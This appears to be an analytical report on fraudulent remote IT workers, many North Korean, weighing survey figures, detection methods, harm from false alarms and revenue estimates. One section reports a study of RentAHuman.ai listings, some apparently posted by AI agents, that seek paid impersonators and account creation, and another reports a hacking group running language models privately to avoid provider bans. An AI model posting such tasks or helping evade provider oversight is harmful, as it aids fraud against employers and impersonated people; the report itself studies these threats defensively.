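| HireRight, 2025 | More than 1,000 HR, risk and recruiting staff | About one in six reported identity fraud | Yes |
| Greenhouse, 2025 | American hiring managers, among 665 managers and recruiters | 18% had caught a deepfake applicant | Yes |
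| iprospectcheck, 2026 | 1,500 managers and owners | 18.5% had met or suspected candidate fraud | Yes |
| iHire, 2026 | Employers | 23.6% had received a fake or fraudulent applicant in the past year | No |
| Checkr, 2025 | 3,000 American managers | 31% had interviewed someone with a fake identity; 35% had seen someone other than the applicant take part in a virtual interview | Yes |
| Checkr, 2026 | 3,000 hiring managers | 40% had interviewed someone with a fake identity | Yes |
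| GetReal Security | IT, security, risk and fraud leaders | 41% said their organisation had hired a fake candidate | Yes |
| HYPR, 2026 | 500 American HR executives | 98% had experienced candidate fraud | Yes |

The survey results range from about one in six to nearly all respondents. Commercial interest may have raised some of the figures, but it cannot fully explain the range, because the lowest figures in the table also come from companies that sell checks. The questions also differ a great deal. "Candidate fraud" can include an exaggerated CV, and some surveys asked managers what they had seen themselves, while others asked what had happened anywhere in an organisation. A large employer that receives thousands of applications a year will almost certainly get at least one fake, so a high percentage of employers can be affected even if only a tiny percentage of applicants are fake.

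Checkr's figure for fake identities rose from 31 to 40 per cent in a year, a steep increase if both surveys asked similar managers the same question. The finding in the title of Checkr's *68% of Hiring Managers Say AI-Powered Fraud Is Outpacing Detection* (2026) measures opinion. In 2025, 62 per cent agreed with a similar statement.

HYPR's results on fraudulent hires need the most caution. Coker reports that 42 per cent of fraudulent candidates passed screening and started work. Employers found 3 per cent of those hires on the first day, another 77 per cent within six days and the remaining 20 per cent within three weeks. These figures leave out impostors who go unnoticed for as long as Kim Kwang Jin, who allegedly worked remotely for an Atlanta company for about 15 months before stealing anything.

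Gartner's best-known number is its July 2025 forecast that one in four candidate profiles worldwide would be fake by 2028. In October, Gartner (2025) added that these profiles would "contain material identity misrepresentation". Gartner did not explain in either announcement how it arrived at the number. The forecast is also a share of profiles, whereas the 6 per cent is a share of people. The cell that Nisos infiltrated had at most 22 operatives and sent more than 166,000 applications in ten months, so the share of fake profiles could rise sharply while the number of fraudsters stayed the same.

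### A marketplace where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman.ai, launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to do tasks. Requesters can post tasks through the website, a programming interface, or the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Two coders separately judged whether each listing was relevant to security, and their agreement was strong (0.86, where 1 is perfect).

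The two software channels supplied 99 listings, or 32.7 per cent. The share that AI agents posted could be higher or lower, because a person can use the programming interface and an agent can fill in the web form. The timing suggests automation in some cases. One account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds.

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts or obtaining credentials | 8 | $13 |
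| Representing somebody else | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Gathering or checking information about places and people | 12 | $10 |
| Following or commenting on social media for pay | 5 | $1 |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 |

One poster wanted workers to open Gmail and Google Voice accounts, and offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. The most explicit impersonation listing sought a native English speaker to play a supplied profile "in all interview stages and day-to-day team communications", at $60 an hour for an estimated 30 hours. A related listing from the same poster attracted 72 applications. The explicit listing came through the web form, so a person probably wrote it, which makes it better evidence of demand for paid impersonators than of AI agents hiring them.

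The study's abstract gives $25 as the median price of abuse, but that is the median for all the listings except two jokes. The six categories of abuse contain 35 listings, but a later test of screening rules refers to 51 abusive ones. Requesters had filled fewer than 3 per cent of the 12,049 places on offer, so most of these tasks may never have been done.

A later audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), examined 779 task listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 30.9 per cent asked for proof of identity and 24.4 per cent required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account. Requesters may have honest reasons for both demands, but a dishonest one could reuse what the worker hands over. The platforms labelled 72 of the requesters' listings as coming from an agent or bot, and these appeared under only 20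 display names. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, cautions that researchers need to repeat such measurements on other platforms and at other times before estimating how common the abuse is.

### North Korean or not

In October 2026 the FBI stated that no country other than North Korea had put "nation-state level organizational resources" and technical talent from across its population into this kind of employment fraud. The claim is credible, but it compares countries and doesn't show how many fraudulent applicants are North Korean. The FBI also based it on its own investigations, which might have missed another government that carefully placed a few people.

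Most applicants who lie about their identity are almost certainly not North Korean. If just one in 100 of the millions of people who apply for jobs in the United States each year used a proxy, that would be tens of thousands of people, compared with the "thousands" of North Korean workers the FBI describes. A company advertising a remote software job could see very different proportions, because North Korean teams apply so often.

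An employer that catches an impostor may still be unable to tell whether North Korea is behind the fraud, because North Korean teams often hire third parties. A freelancer in Pakistan who does the work for a North Korean team leaves much the same traces as one who does it for an overstretched American developer. The two cases differ in who hired the freelancer and who keeps the rest of the salary, which the employer cannot see.

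Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong's case could easily have passed for ordinary CV fraud if his employer had dismissed him for incompetence. According to the US Department of Justice, he attended an online interview with the chief executive of a Virginia technology company in March 2023 and showed his own driving licence and American passport. His CV falsely claimed a degree and 16 years as a software developer. The department said that the overseas conspirators who did his work got into government systems from China. SecurityWeek reported his guilty plea in those terms and mentioned North Korean schemes as background, whereas The Record's headline on his sentencing called the case a North Korean scheme.

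## How fraudulent workers are found

Employers, security firms and police have caught fraudulent workers at almost every stage, from the application to several months into the job. Usually somebody noticed one oddity, looked closer and found others.

### Before the job offer

Amazon screens applications with AI models and has people review the ones they flag. The models look for links to nearly 200 suspect institutions, anomalies across applications and inconsistent locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*. Kell reports that North Korean applicants tend to put a plus sign before an American phone number, which most Americans leave out. They also list past employers that do no real business. Some of these companies have a registered address and a person who confirms past employment, so calling to check a reference would not reveal the fraud.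 Plenty of honest applicants also use the plus sign or attended one of the suspect institutions, so people need to review what the models flag.

Contact details can also be suspiciously new. Fortune (2025) describes an applicant called Anthony whose email address and phone number had been linked to his name for only a few weeks. He claimed to have worked at Meta, but staff who were there at the time did not know him. Neither fact proves much, since honest people change their phone numbers and Meta is large, but together they were a good reason to ask more questions.

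Other companies had sent the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken a list of email addresses linked to North Korean applicants, and one matched the address of a person applying for a job there. On the first call, the candidate joined under a different name from the one on the CV, quickly changed it, and occasionally switched voices, as if someone was coaching them. Kraken then searched data from old security breaches and found a network of false identities. Other companies had already hired people using several of them.

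Kraken kept interviewing the candidate to study their methods. In the last interview, its security chief and colleagues asked the candidate to hold up an identity document and recommend restaurants in the city where they claimed to live. The candidate became flustered and could not answer convincingly. But Kraken's *How we identified a North Korean hacker* shows that the company was already confident by then that the candidate was an impostor. The case is therefore better evidence for sharing email addresses than for asking about restaurants, since an honest person who had just moved might also fail that question.

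Checking documents mostly catches careless forgers. The FBI (2025) advises employers to look for misspellings, and the electricity bills in the Australian healthcare case had several. Detecting a better forgery requires outside information. In August 2026 Huntress found that the name, birth date and location on one worker's driving licence matched those of a man whose police photograph was online, but the faces differed. Interviewers can still spot many face swaps on video, although Unit 42 warns that the flaws that reveal them are rapidly disappearing.

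### After the offer

A request to send the laptop somewhere other than the persona's home is a standard warning sign, but cases in which it led to discovery are hard to find. The Californian defence contractor sent a supposed Californian's laptop to New Jersey and still let him start work. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Welling, Shaheen and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the American firm Holland & Knight, recommend delivering laptops only to verified addresses where the recipient must show photo identification, or having a colleague hand them over. They also expect dismissed workers to reapply under new names, so they suggest comparing new delivery addresses and bank details with those from earlier incidents.

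Log-in records have exposed more fraudulent workers. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that the delayed keystrokes that exposed the contractor at Amazon suggested he was probably half a world away. In *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet's Insider Access Campaign*, Agarwal and Jamodkar (2025) describe another pattern, in which one device repeatedly approved log-ins for several supposedly separate employees of the same company. Accounts that first signed in from Western addresses later signed in from Russia, China or elsewhere in Asia. Microsoft sent more than 200 notifications, and customers disabled the contractors' accounts. Microsoft says it protected more than 40 organisations, but does not give the number of workers.

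Microsoft wrote in April 2026 that a burst of "impossible travel" alerts in the first months of a job can be an early warning of fraud. These alerts mean that an account has signed in from two places too far apart for one person to reach in time. VPN Central's *Microsoft says Jasper Sleet uses fake IT worker identities* describes a sign from before the interview, when outside accounts repeatedly send automated queries to a company's recruiting software.

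The work itself is a less reliable clue. Amazon's Schmidt told Kell that the quality of the impostors' code is "markedly lower" when they work in the office than when they work remotely, which would make sense if someone else writes the code at home. But some victims told Microsoft that these workers were among their most talented employees, so good work does not prove a worker's identity.

Shared bank accounts are less useful to a single employer, which may have only one of a helper's personas on its payroll and so can't see that the account is shared. In the published cases, investigators have mostly used payments to trace schemes they already knew about.

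### Tips from outside

Some employers learn about a fraudulent worker from an outside security firm. Huntress began one of its August investigations after another security firm warned the client, and Nisos told a chief executive that his missing employee was a North Korean operative.

Police sometimes find a fraudulent worker first. Park (2026), in *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*, reports that in 2025 South Korean police detected, without outside help, a suspected North Korean developer at a private company. When they announced the case in October 2026, the first of its kind disclosed by the country's authorities, they were still tracing his pay and looking for accomplices.

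Researchers can also find fraudulent workers through data from the workers' own computers. SpyCloud's *How We Identified Fake North Korean IT Workers Using Identity Matching* describes searching logs of login details and files copied from these computers. In some logs, analysts found a real American developer's CV beside a near copy with a new name, photograph and contact details. An employer who saw only the copy would have had no reason to doubt it.

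### The official warning signs

The alert that the FBI and ten allied governments published in July 2026 lists 15 signs, nine for companies that run job platforms and six for anyone hiring:

| What to check | Signs on a job platform | Signs when hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Several accounts use one identity document; documents look forged or edited | Face does not match the photo ID, or the video looks manipulated; the profile's language is unnatural for the claimed country |
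| Money | The account holder's name differs from the name on the payment account; names, contact details or bank details change often | The worker asks for cryptocurrency or offers unusually low rates |
| Log-ins | Several accounts share an internet address; one account uses several addresses in a short time; sessions last unusually long | No separate sign |
| Conduct | Total hours are unnaturally high; the user posts false reviews of their own account | The worker refuses video meetings; several people seem to be using the account |

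The governments consider these signs suspicious when several apply together. Many also apply to honest people. For example, a developer in a poorer country may charge low rates and prefer cryptocurrency because bank transfers are slow or expensive.

The FBI went further in October, stating that no single indicator reliably identifies the workers. It recommends "identity in depth", in which the employer keeps checking identity throughout the job and combines what recruiters, managers, security staff and IT staff each know. The term is modelled on the security practice of layering defences. After hiring, the signs include remote desktop software, hardware for controlling a laptop from elsewhere, programs unrelated to the job, and frequent changes of bank account or street address.

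Some employers prefer a single test. Harrison Leggio, a start-up founder, asks applicants to say something negative about Kim Jong Un before he will arrange a call. He told Fortune (2025) that suspected impostors usually panic and block him, and he called the question a seemingly "foolproof" filter. In a video that spread in April 2026, one suspect pretended not to understand the same request, then hung up.

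The question probably unsettles many North Koreans, who could face punishment for answering it, but a hired stand-in from another country could answer without hesitation. Leggio also cannot count the impostors who passed, because he would have taken them for genuine applicants. Other single rules have similar gaps. Checking only for new accounts would have cleared one suspect in Security Alliance's *Case Studies*, who had a GitHub profile from 2013, a Twitter account from 2012 and more than ten years of activity online.

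### Why several weak signs can beat one good test

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a company's remote jobs and 100 of them are impostors. The company's test is 95 per cent accurate, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of impostors and clears 95 per cent of honest applicants. It catches 95 impostors but also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 honest applicants, or 495 people, so only about one in six flagged applicants is an impostor.

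Suppose the company has five weak signs of fraud instead of the test. Each appears in 70 per cent of impostors and 10 per cent of honest applicants, so any one of them is much less accurate than the test. The company looks more closely only at people who show at least three.

| Method | Impostors flagged, of 100 | Honest people flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flagged people who are impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
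| One weak sign | 70 | 990 | 7% |
| One test, 95% accurate | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| At least three of five weak signs | 84 | 85 | 50% |
| The same, after impostors learn to avoid one sign | 65 | 85 | 43% |

An honest applicant often shows one sign by chance but rarely shows three. The chance of any particular three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, and there are ten ways to pick three signs from five, so the chance of showing at least three is a little under 1 per cent. Most impostors show three or more. Requiring three signs misses 11 more impostors than the single test but flags 410 fewer honest people.

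The last row shows the FBI's other argument for layered checks. If impostors learn to avoid one of the five signs a company checks for, it still catches about two-thirds of them, whereas it would catch nobody if it relied on that sign alone.

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but they often are not. An honest employee who uses a virtual private network (VPN) while traveling might trigger every location check. Employers therefore learn more from signs with different causes, such as a document problem and a payment mismatch, than from five measures of location.

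The result also depends heavily on how common impostors are. Pindrop, a voice security company that sells fraud detection, told Fortune that by its own count roughly 100 of 827 applicants for one developer job had used fake identities. At 12 per cent, the same 95 per cent test would flag 1,140 impostors and 440 honest people in every 10,000, which means nearly three-quarters of the people flagged would be impostors. Few vacancies will attract that many fake applicants, so a test that works well for remote developers could still do more harm than good across a whole company.

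### Whom false alarms hurt

If 1 per cent of 10,000 applicants are impostors, and a test correctly classifies 95 per cent of both impostors and honest applicants, an employer who rejected everyone the test flagged would turn away 495 honest people to stop 95 impostors. A flag should therefore lead to another check, such as a video call, and the employer should base the decision on the result. Extra checks slow the process, though, and good candidates may give up.

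The FBI warned that lists of banned names can also keep identity theft victims out of jobs. One of the workers in the healthcare case had the same full name as a real person in that industry, whose online photos looked nothing like the photos on the worker's documents. Blocking that name would have hurt the real person while the worker moved on to another name.

Investigators can also wrongly suspect the real person whose identity an applicant has borrowed. Okta called it "a happy false-positive" when the LinkedIn profile that the applicant JJ had borrowed turned out to belong to a genuine person. If that man's former employer had acted on the name alone, it could have wrongly accused him.

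The most serious problem is treating nationality and accent as signs of fraud. A press account in the AI Incident Database describes how a start-up founder, Wijckmans, became suspicious of applicants with Anglo names, Asian faces and strong foreign accents. The applicant he describes in most detail also had a poor connection and a virtual background. Many honest Americans fit this entire description. His better evidence was a reflection in the candidate's glasses, which showed messages scrolling through a chat window during the interview.

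American law limits how far an employer may act on such impressions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment decisions based on race or national origin. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Best Practices for Recruiting and Hiring Workers* explains that the Immigration and Nationality Act bans discrimination by citizenship status and national origin in hiring and firing. Welling and colleagues advise giving every applicant for similar jobs the same checks and recording an objective reason, such as a mismatched document, for each decision. Asking only Asian candidates about Kim Jong Un would fail that standard.

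Official advice on detecting impostors can harm honest applicants. The FBI suggests that requiring an American passport hinders impostors. But Welling and colleagues warn that demanding a specific document when verifying a new employee's right to work can be unlawful discrimination. A passport requirement would also exclude many lawful residents who are not citizens. The July alert treats language mistakes as a warning sign, but an honest immigrant who writes his own application may make them too.

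### Account bans and shared information

Platform companies can use evidence that no employer has. Microsoft uses a machine learning system that combines many weak signs to identify the accounts most likely to belong to North Korean workers. Analysts review these accounts, and the company warns affected customers. Microsoft cautions that a match does not guarantee that the worker is North Korean.

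By June 2025 Microsoft had also suspended 3,000 consumer email accounts that North Korean workers had created. Probably far fewer people were behind them, since one worker may run several personas and new addresses are free. Closing an account interrupts applications in progress but does little lasting damage, while sharing the address can do more, as Kraken's case showed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have banned accounts too. OpenAI said it had shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities. Its argument that the operators' use of AI exposed them has some merit, because a team that used ChatGPT to write CVs, recruit laptop hosts and plan remote access left a record of all three with one company, while an employer would have seen only the CV. But a ban also warns the user and stops the company from watching the account. Kraken and Nisos learned a great deal by letting their impostors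 continue, which is easier for a company watching one applicant under controlled conditions.

### Models on private machines

One North Korean hacking group has begun to run language models on its own machines, as Schneier had expected malicious users to do. In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security firm, published an analysis of a server that the espionage group Kimsuky used to control infected computers. The firm found traces of three programs that run language models on a private machine, so prompts don't have to go to an outside company. One had created key files that appear only after its first launch. Another had a database that lets a model search the user's own documents.

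Genians judged that Kimsuky was still learning, and found no sign that it was training its own models. The server also held software components for connecting to OpenAI's services, so the group may intend to keep using them. The newsletter writer cyberwarrior76, in *The Offline Turn*, considers the evidence credible but notes that it comes from one firm, with no independent confirmation. The writer also sees the move offline as a response to account bans. That is plausible, though an espionage group handling stolen documents would have reason to avoid foreign AI services even without bans.

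None of this is evidence about the IT workers. Kimsuky belongs to North Korea's military intelligence service and steals information, while the workers' known AI use has mostly involved ordinary commercial products. Their requests are also less likely to stand out, because many ordinary users ask for help fixing code or improving a CV. But if the workers did switch to private models, AI companies would ban fewer of them, and the drop in bans could easily be mistaken for a decline in the scheme.

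### Which cases get counted

Every method finds workers who resemble those investigators already know. After its first August case, Huntress searched its other customers' computers for the same two hardware devices and found one more worker. That search would have missed anyone who controlled a laptop by other means. Microsoft's system gives weight to log-ins from China and Russia, so it is less likely to notice a job that a North Korean team has passed to a freelancer in Nigeria. Each confirmed case adds to the signs investigators look for next.

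The workers also adapt to improved detection, which the FBI says is partly why they hire helpers. Their move to smaller laptop farms makes it less likely that many accounts share an internet address, one of the signs in the July alert. A fall in detected cases could therefore mean fewer workers or better concealment, and a rise could mean only that more companies have started looking.

Mislabeling also distorts the count. Employers who know the warning signs of North Korean fraud may blame North Korea for any impostor who shows them. In October 2024 a second security company, HYPR, caught a fake IT worker who was not North Korean, according to Axios' *Fake IT worker schemes expand beyond North Korea* (2024). An employer that does not check where an impostor is from may later report its guess as fact in a survey.

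Publicly known cases probably overrepresent careless workers, such as the man who tried to load malware at KnowBe4 on his first evening. A competent programmer with a willing American helper would show few of the 15 signs, so the most successful fraudulent workers are the least likely to be counted.

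## How many workers, how much money, and how much AI adds

The best-hidden workers never appear in a case file, so every figure for the scheme's total size is an estimate, and the estimates differ. In March 2026 the Treasury Department estimated the scheme's revenue at nearly $800 million for 2024 alone. *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* (Gerut, 2025) cites an FBI estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars to $1 billion over five years. Published estimates of the workforce range from about 1,500 to 100,000 people.

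Many of these numbers reach the public through news reports, which seldom explain the method. Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* summarises the UN panel of experts' March 2024 estimate. *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months* (Gerut, 2025) is a second Fortune article on CrowdStrike's count of infiltrated companies. iTnews' *Fake IT worker threat spreads outside tech sector in Australia* reports Okta's latest figures, which the company gave at a conference in 2026. The claim that nearly every company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms by revenue, has hired a North Korean comes from Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market*.

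| Estimate | Who and when | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250–600 million a year | UN panel of experts, 2024 | Estimate for about 4,000 workers | The headcount is itself uncertain |
| $350–800 million in 2024 | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, 2025 | Information from member governments | Most of the range is too high for the team's own headcount |
| Nearly $800 million in 2024 | Treasury Department, 2026 | Not stated | Probably the top of the range above |
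| Hundreds of millions to $1 billion in five years | FBI, 2025 | Not stated | Conflicts with the Treasury's figure |
| 3,000–10,000 workers abroad | UN panel of experts, 2023 | Not stated | Very wide range |
| 1,000–2,000 workers abroad, 450–1,200 in North Korea | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, early 2025 | Governments' estimates, country by country | The team calls it conservative |
| 1,000–10,000 fake employees | Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, 2025 | Personal judgement | Little more than a guess |
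| 100,000 IT workers | News reports, 2026 | Misreading of a UN figure | Includes builders, waiters and medical staff |
| More than 320 companies in a year, up 220% | CrowdStrike, 2025 | Its own investigations | Rises when more companies look |
| 130 identities, 6,500 interviews, over 5,000 companies | Okta, 2025 | Tracing known identities | Counts interviews, not jobs |
| A few hundred identities, 25,000 interviews, 6,000 organisations | Okta, 2026 | The same, over eight years | Counts interviews, not jobs |
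| Nearly every Fortune 500 company | Axios, 2025 | Remarks by nine security officials | No count of companies |

### Where the 100,000 came from

The UN panel wrote in March 2024 that about 100,000 North Koreans had worked abroad in some 40 countries in 2023 and had earned about $500 million. They worked in construction, hospitality, medicine and information technology. According to NK News, this information came from one member state. The panel separately estimated that there were about 3,000 IT workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea.

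In 2026, publications began to confuse the estimate of all North Korean workers abroad with the estimate of IT workers alone. Flare and IBM X-Force repeated the figure of 100,000 and mentioned sewing factories and construction sites, so a careful reader could tell that it covered every trade. But they put it in an introduction to the IT workers, directly after the UN's 2023 estimate of 3,000 to 10,000. That estimate counted only IT staff, but they described it as the number of "North Korean overseas workers" without saying so. Tom's Hardware then reported that a "100,000-strong army" of IT workers with fake identities earned $500 million a year.

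The figure of 100,000 cannot be right for IT workers. If that many people had shared the Treasury's $800 million, each would have earned $8,000 in the year, less than the usual monthly quota. The $500 million figure works out at $5,000 each, which is plausible for a labourer but far too low for a programmer on an American salary.

The figures for Russia could easily be misread in a similar way. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that in early 2025 Russian companies had contracts for more than 40,000 North Korean workers, and warns that Russia may be preparing to receive many thousands more IT workers. The contracts it lists for IT staff cover about 400 people, or about 1 per cent of the 40,000: roughly 100 at a Moscow college, 90 at a firm in Ussuriysk, and the rest at another Moscow company and several in and around Vladivostok. Another 400 would more than double the 150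 to 300 IT workers the team found in Russia.

### Checking the money against the workers

The monitoring team counted between 1,450 and 3,200 workers in North Korea and abroad. It gives $10,000 a month as the average wage abroad and says workers in North Korea may earn about the same. If they do, the whole workforce would earn between $174 million and $384 million a year, which barely overlaps with the team's revenue estimate of $350 million to $800 million.

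The Chapman case gives another unit of measurement, since its jobs brought in about $55,000 each for as long as they lasted.

| Total for one year | Equivalent in Chapman-sized jobs | Workers needed at $10,000 a month | Monthly earnings if there were 3,200 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million (the most the FBI's range allows on average) | 3,600 | 1,700 | $5,200 |
| $350 million (monitoring team's lowest) | 6,300 | 2,900 | $9,100 |
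| $600 million (UN panel's highest) | 10,800 | 5,000 | $15,600 |
| $800 million (Treasury) | 14,500 | 6,700 | $20,800 |

Reaching the team's lowest total would take about 2,900 workers, which is consistent with the number of workers it counted. The Treasury's figure would take about 6,700, more than twice the team's highest count.

The team may have undercounted the workers. It calls its count conservative, and one member government thought there were 4,000 in 2021. The UN panel allowed for as many as 10,000 abroad in 2023. If the true number in 2024 was near 6,700, the $800 million figure is about right and the team's headcount is far too low.

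Alternatively, the workers may earn much more than $10,000 a month. To reach $800 million, 3,200 workers would have had to average $250,000 each in a year. American guidance from 2022 said that one worker might earn more than $300,000, but that describes the best earners. The 130 workers in the St. Louis indictment averaged about $9,400 a month, and freelancers in the files that Flare and IBM X-Force studied made $2,000 to $10,000. 38 North interprets the monitoring team's evidence to mean that workers typically earn $3,500 to $10,000, and that top performers earn much more.

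Even the $10,000 average is weakly supported. The monitoring team cites two news articles for it, and one of them covers the St. Louis indictment, in which $10,000 was a target rather than a measure of actual earnings.

American salaries are the best argument for a higher total. Nike told the court in Chapman's case that it had paid one of her workers about $75,000 over five months, or $15,000 a month. If 3,200 workers each held about 1.4 jobs at that rate all year, they would bring in $800 million. But many rely on freelance contracts, and if the average job in the Chapman case paid Nike's rate, it lasted less than four months. Workers also spend time between jobs looking for the next one.

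Subcontracting could also explain part of the gap. A team that wins a $100,000 job and pays a programmer in Pakistan a fraction of that to do it collects revenue without doing the programming itself. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the revenue comes from such arrangements, so it could be $10 million or $300 million.

Data from the cell that Nisos infiltrated can be used to check the official range. The cell received 76 job offers in about ten months for up to 22 operatives, or about four offers a year each. If the whole workforce did as well and every offer led to a job like those in the Chapman case, the scheme would earn between about $330 million and $730 million a year, almost the same as the official range. However, one member of the cell lost his new job within days, so many offers must be worth far less than $55,000. The calculation also relies on a single cell, which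 may have been unusually busy.

The FBI's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. If the scheme earned $800 million in 2024 and no more than $1 billion in five years, it earned at most $200 million in the other four years combined. But the UN panel estimated at least $250 million a year since 2018. The difference between total wages and the state's share cannot explain this discrepancy, because the FBI estimates that the government receives 85 to 90 per cent. The bureau may have counted only money it had traced, or only money from American employers. Conant and Tilley gave an even lower figure, writing that the workers had earned "tens of millions of dollars for the regime".

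If prosecutors are right, the schemes they have described in the St. Louis, Chapman, Wang, Ohio and smaller cases earned roughly $116 million in total. Those cases span several years, and three-quarters of the money comes from one indictment that has not been tested in court, but the total is a rough minimum for what the wider scheme has earned.

The Treasury's figure adds little to the monitoring team's range. The United States belongs to the team, and "nearly $800 million" matches the top of the range, so the department probably quoted only the highest figure. CSIS quotes the full range but says the workers earn it "annually", although the team gave it for 2024 only. Only a total of around $350 million to $400 million is consistent with the team's headcount, average wage and revenue. A total of $800 million is possible only if there are thousands more workers than anyone has located or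 if the workers earn about twice what the records suggest.

The monitoring team, the only source that compares one year with the next, describes 2024 as a modest decrease from 2023. The difference between the UN panel's maximum of $600 million and the Treasury's $800 million may therefore not reflect growth.

### Money that workers stole

The workers may bring in more than wages. According to 38 North, the monitoring team links some IT workers to cryptocurrency thefts, including a probable role in the 2024 theft from Munchables, an online game. The thieves exploited the programs that held players' money and took tokens then worth $62.5 million, about what 520 workers would earn in a year at $10,000 a month.

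The Munchables thieves then struggled to move the tokens and showed little skill at hiding them, which 38 North takes as a sign that they were programmers rather than trained hackers. The attribution is tentative, but if it is right, this theft by workers was much larger than the ones prosecutors have alleged in Atlanta and Serbia.

Thefts by IT workers make the figures harder to add up. The monitoring team separately estimates that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, but it does not explain whether it counts thefts by IT workers in that total or in the $350 million to $800 million estimate for IT work. Even on the highest estimate, North Korea earned less from IT work that year than from theft.

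### How many companies

CrowdStrike found that North Korean workers had got into more than 320 companies in the 12 months before August 2025, a rise of 220 per cent, which implies about 100 the year before. Chapman's workers alone had held jobs at 309 American companies by October 2023. Her total built up over several years, but it suggests that CrowdStrike counted only a small part of the companies infiltrated in the earlier year, and the same may be true of the later one.

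Gerut says the 320 were companies that hired North Korean developers, while Axios says they were incidents CrowdStrike had investigated. Adam Meyers, who runs the CrowdStrike team, told Fortune that they investigated about one incident a day. That is about 365 a year, which is close to 320, so the count is probably the firm's own caseload.

A firm's caseload grows when it gains customers and when customers learn what to ask about. KnowBe4 published its account of hiring a North Korean worker in July 2024, near the start of CrowdStrike's 12-month period, and prosecutors announced several large cases during that period. Some companies that called CrowdStrike that year may have unknowingly employed the same kind of worker the year before.

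Okta's counts have a different limitation, because they measure interviews. Its researchers traced more than 130 identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies. CyberScoop gives the period as four years. The researchers withheld part of their method to avoid alerting the workers, so outsiders cannot check it. The 2026 figures are more instructive because Alex Tilley, one of the researchers, explained how many identities his team had discarded. It began with 40,000 that others had flagged as North Korean, and at least half were false positives. After the team also removed people working from Pakistan, India, Malaysia, the Philippines and Russia, a few hundred remained. These accounted for about 25,000 interviews at about 6,000 organisations in eight years.

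Interviews nearly quadrupled from the 2025 figures, while organisations rose by only a fifth. The later count covers twice as many years and may include follow-up interviews, which the earlier one left out, so the increase doesn't mean that the scheme quadrupled. Both counts are probably small samples, since the Nisos cell alone recorded about 21,700 interviews in ten months, nearly as many as Okta found in eight years.

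The Fortune 500 claim comes from nine security officials, who all told Axios that they had yet to meet a Fortune 500 company that had not accidentally hired a North Korean IT worker. Companies seek out security firms when they have a problem, so these officials were likely to meet affected ones. The officials may also have been talking about the same clients. The article also mentions companies, including Google, that had only seen North Koreans apply.

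The claim is at least possible. Even the lowest official figure for 2024 revenue is equivalent to about 6,300 jobs the size of those in the Chapman case, enough for a dozen at every Fortune 500 company. Large companies also hire thousands of contractors through agencies and may never meet them. The FBI's statement to Fortune that the scheme had affected hundreds of Fortune 500 businesses is safer. DTEX's 7 per cent figure counts customers with suspected cases under investigation at one moment, not customers that had ever hired an impostor.

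Stories about a single vacancy are even weaker evidence of the number of workers. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Axios that within 12 hours of one large client advertising a job, more than 90 per cent of the applicants were suspected North Koreans. The 22-person Nisos cell sent more than 500 applications a day, so one team alone could produce Rubin's result.

### More cases without more workers

Security firms and Amazon report sharp growth, but the government estimates don't show it. The monitoring team thinks revenue fell slightly in 2024, and its headcount for early 2025 is lower than the 4,000 that one government estimated for 2021. However, one member government reports that the number of teams abroad is still rising.

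All of these could be true at once. Suppose better detection means that a worker keeps a job for three months instead of six. To earn the same salary, he must send more applications and get into twice as many companies a year. Security firms would then count twice as many victims, even though the number of workers and the money they earned stayed the same.

Some evidence suggests that jobs are ending sooner, but this remains a guess because nobody has published how long they last. The FBI told Fortune that publicity had made workers more desperate, and that they more often tried to steal data when companies discovered and dismissed them. In an analysis for the monitoring team, Google's Mandiant judged that recently dismissed workers had made more extortion attempts since late October 2024 and had targeted larger organisations. Previously, dismissed workers had sometimes recommended their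 own other personas for the vacancy.

### Other countries and other jobs

Mandiant saw North Korean workers expand well beyond the United States during 2024, with more attempts to get hired by companies in Germany, Portugal and Britain. Some used fake personas and recruitment agencies to get jobs at defence subcontractors and other suppliers to European governments. In Britain, the workers built websites, a jobs marketplace and an application that used AI.

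CrowdStrike has also found laptop farms in Western Europe, set up for supposed Polish and Romanian developers. Meyers attributes the move to US law enforcement, which has made it harder and more expensive to get remote jobs in the United States. Okta's researchers think wider awareness may also have pushed the workers abroad.

Okta's own numbers show little sign that teams are leaving the American market, though. In its 2025 data, 27 per cent of the roles were outside the United States, and Britain, Canada and Germany each accounted for over 2 per cent. In the larger 2026 data, close to a quarter of the organisations were outside the country. A move abroad should have raised the foreign share. Okta acknowledges that its sample probably leans towards American employers, and eight years of data would hide a recent change.

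Australia is the exception. According to iTnews, its share of the non-American organisations rose from 1.7 to 10 per cent over the study, and in the latest six months the number of Australian organisations receiving several approaches rose from around 600 to about 1,200. These figures can't both be for interviews alone, because a quarter of the 6,000 organisations is 1,500 non-American ones, and a tenth of those is 150. The 1,200 must therefore include something broader, probably applications that never led to an interview.

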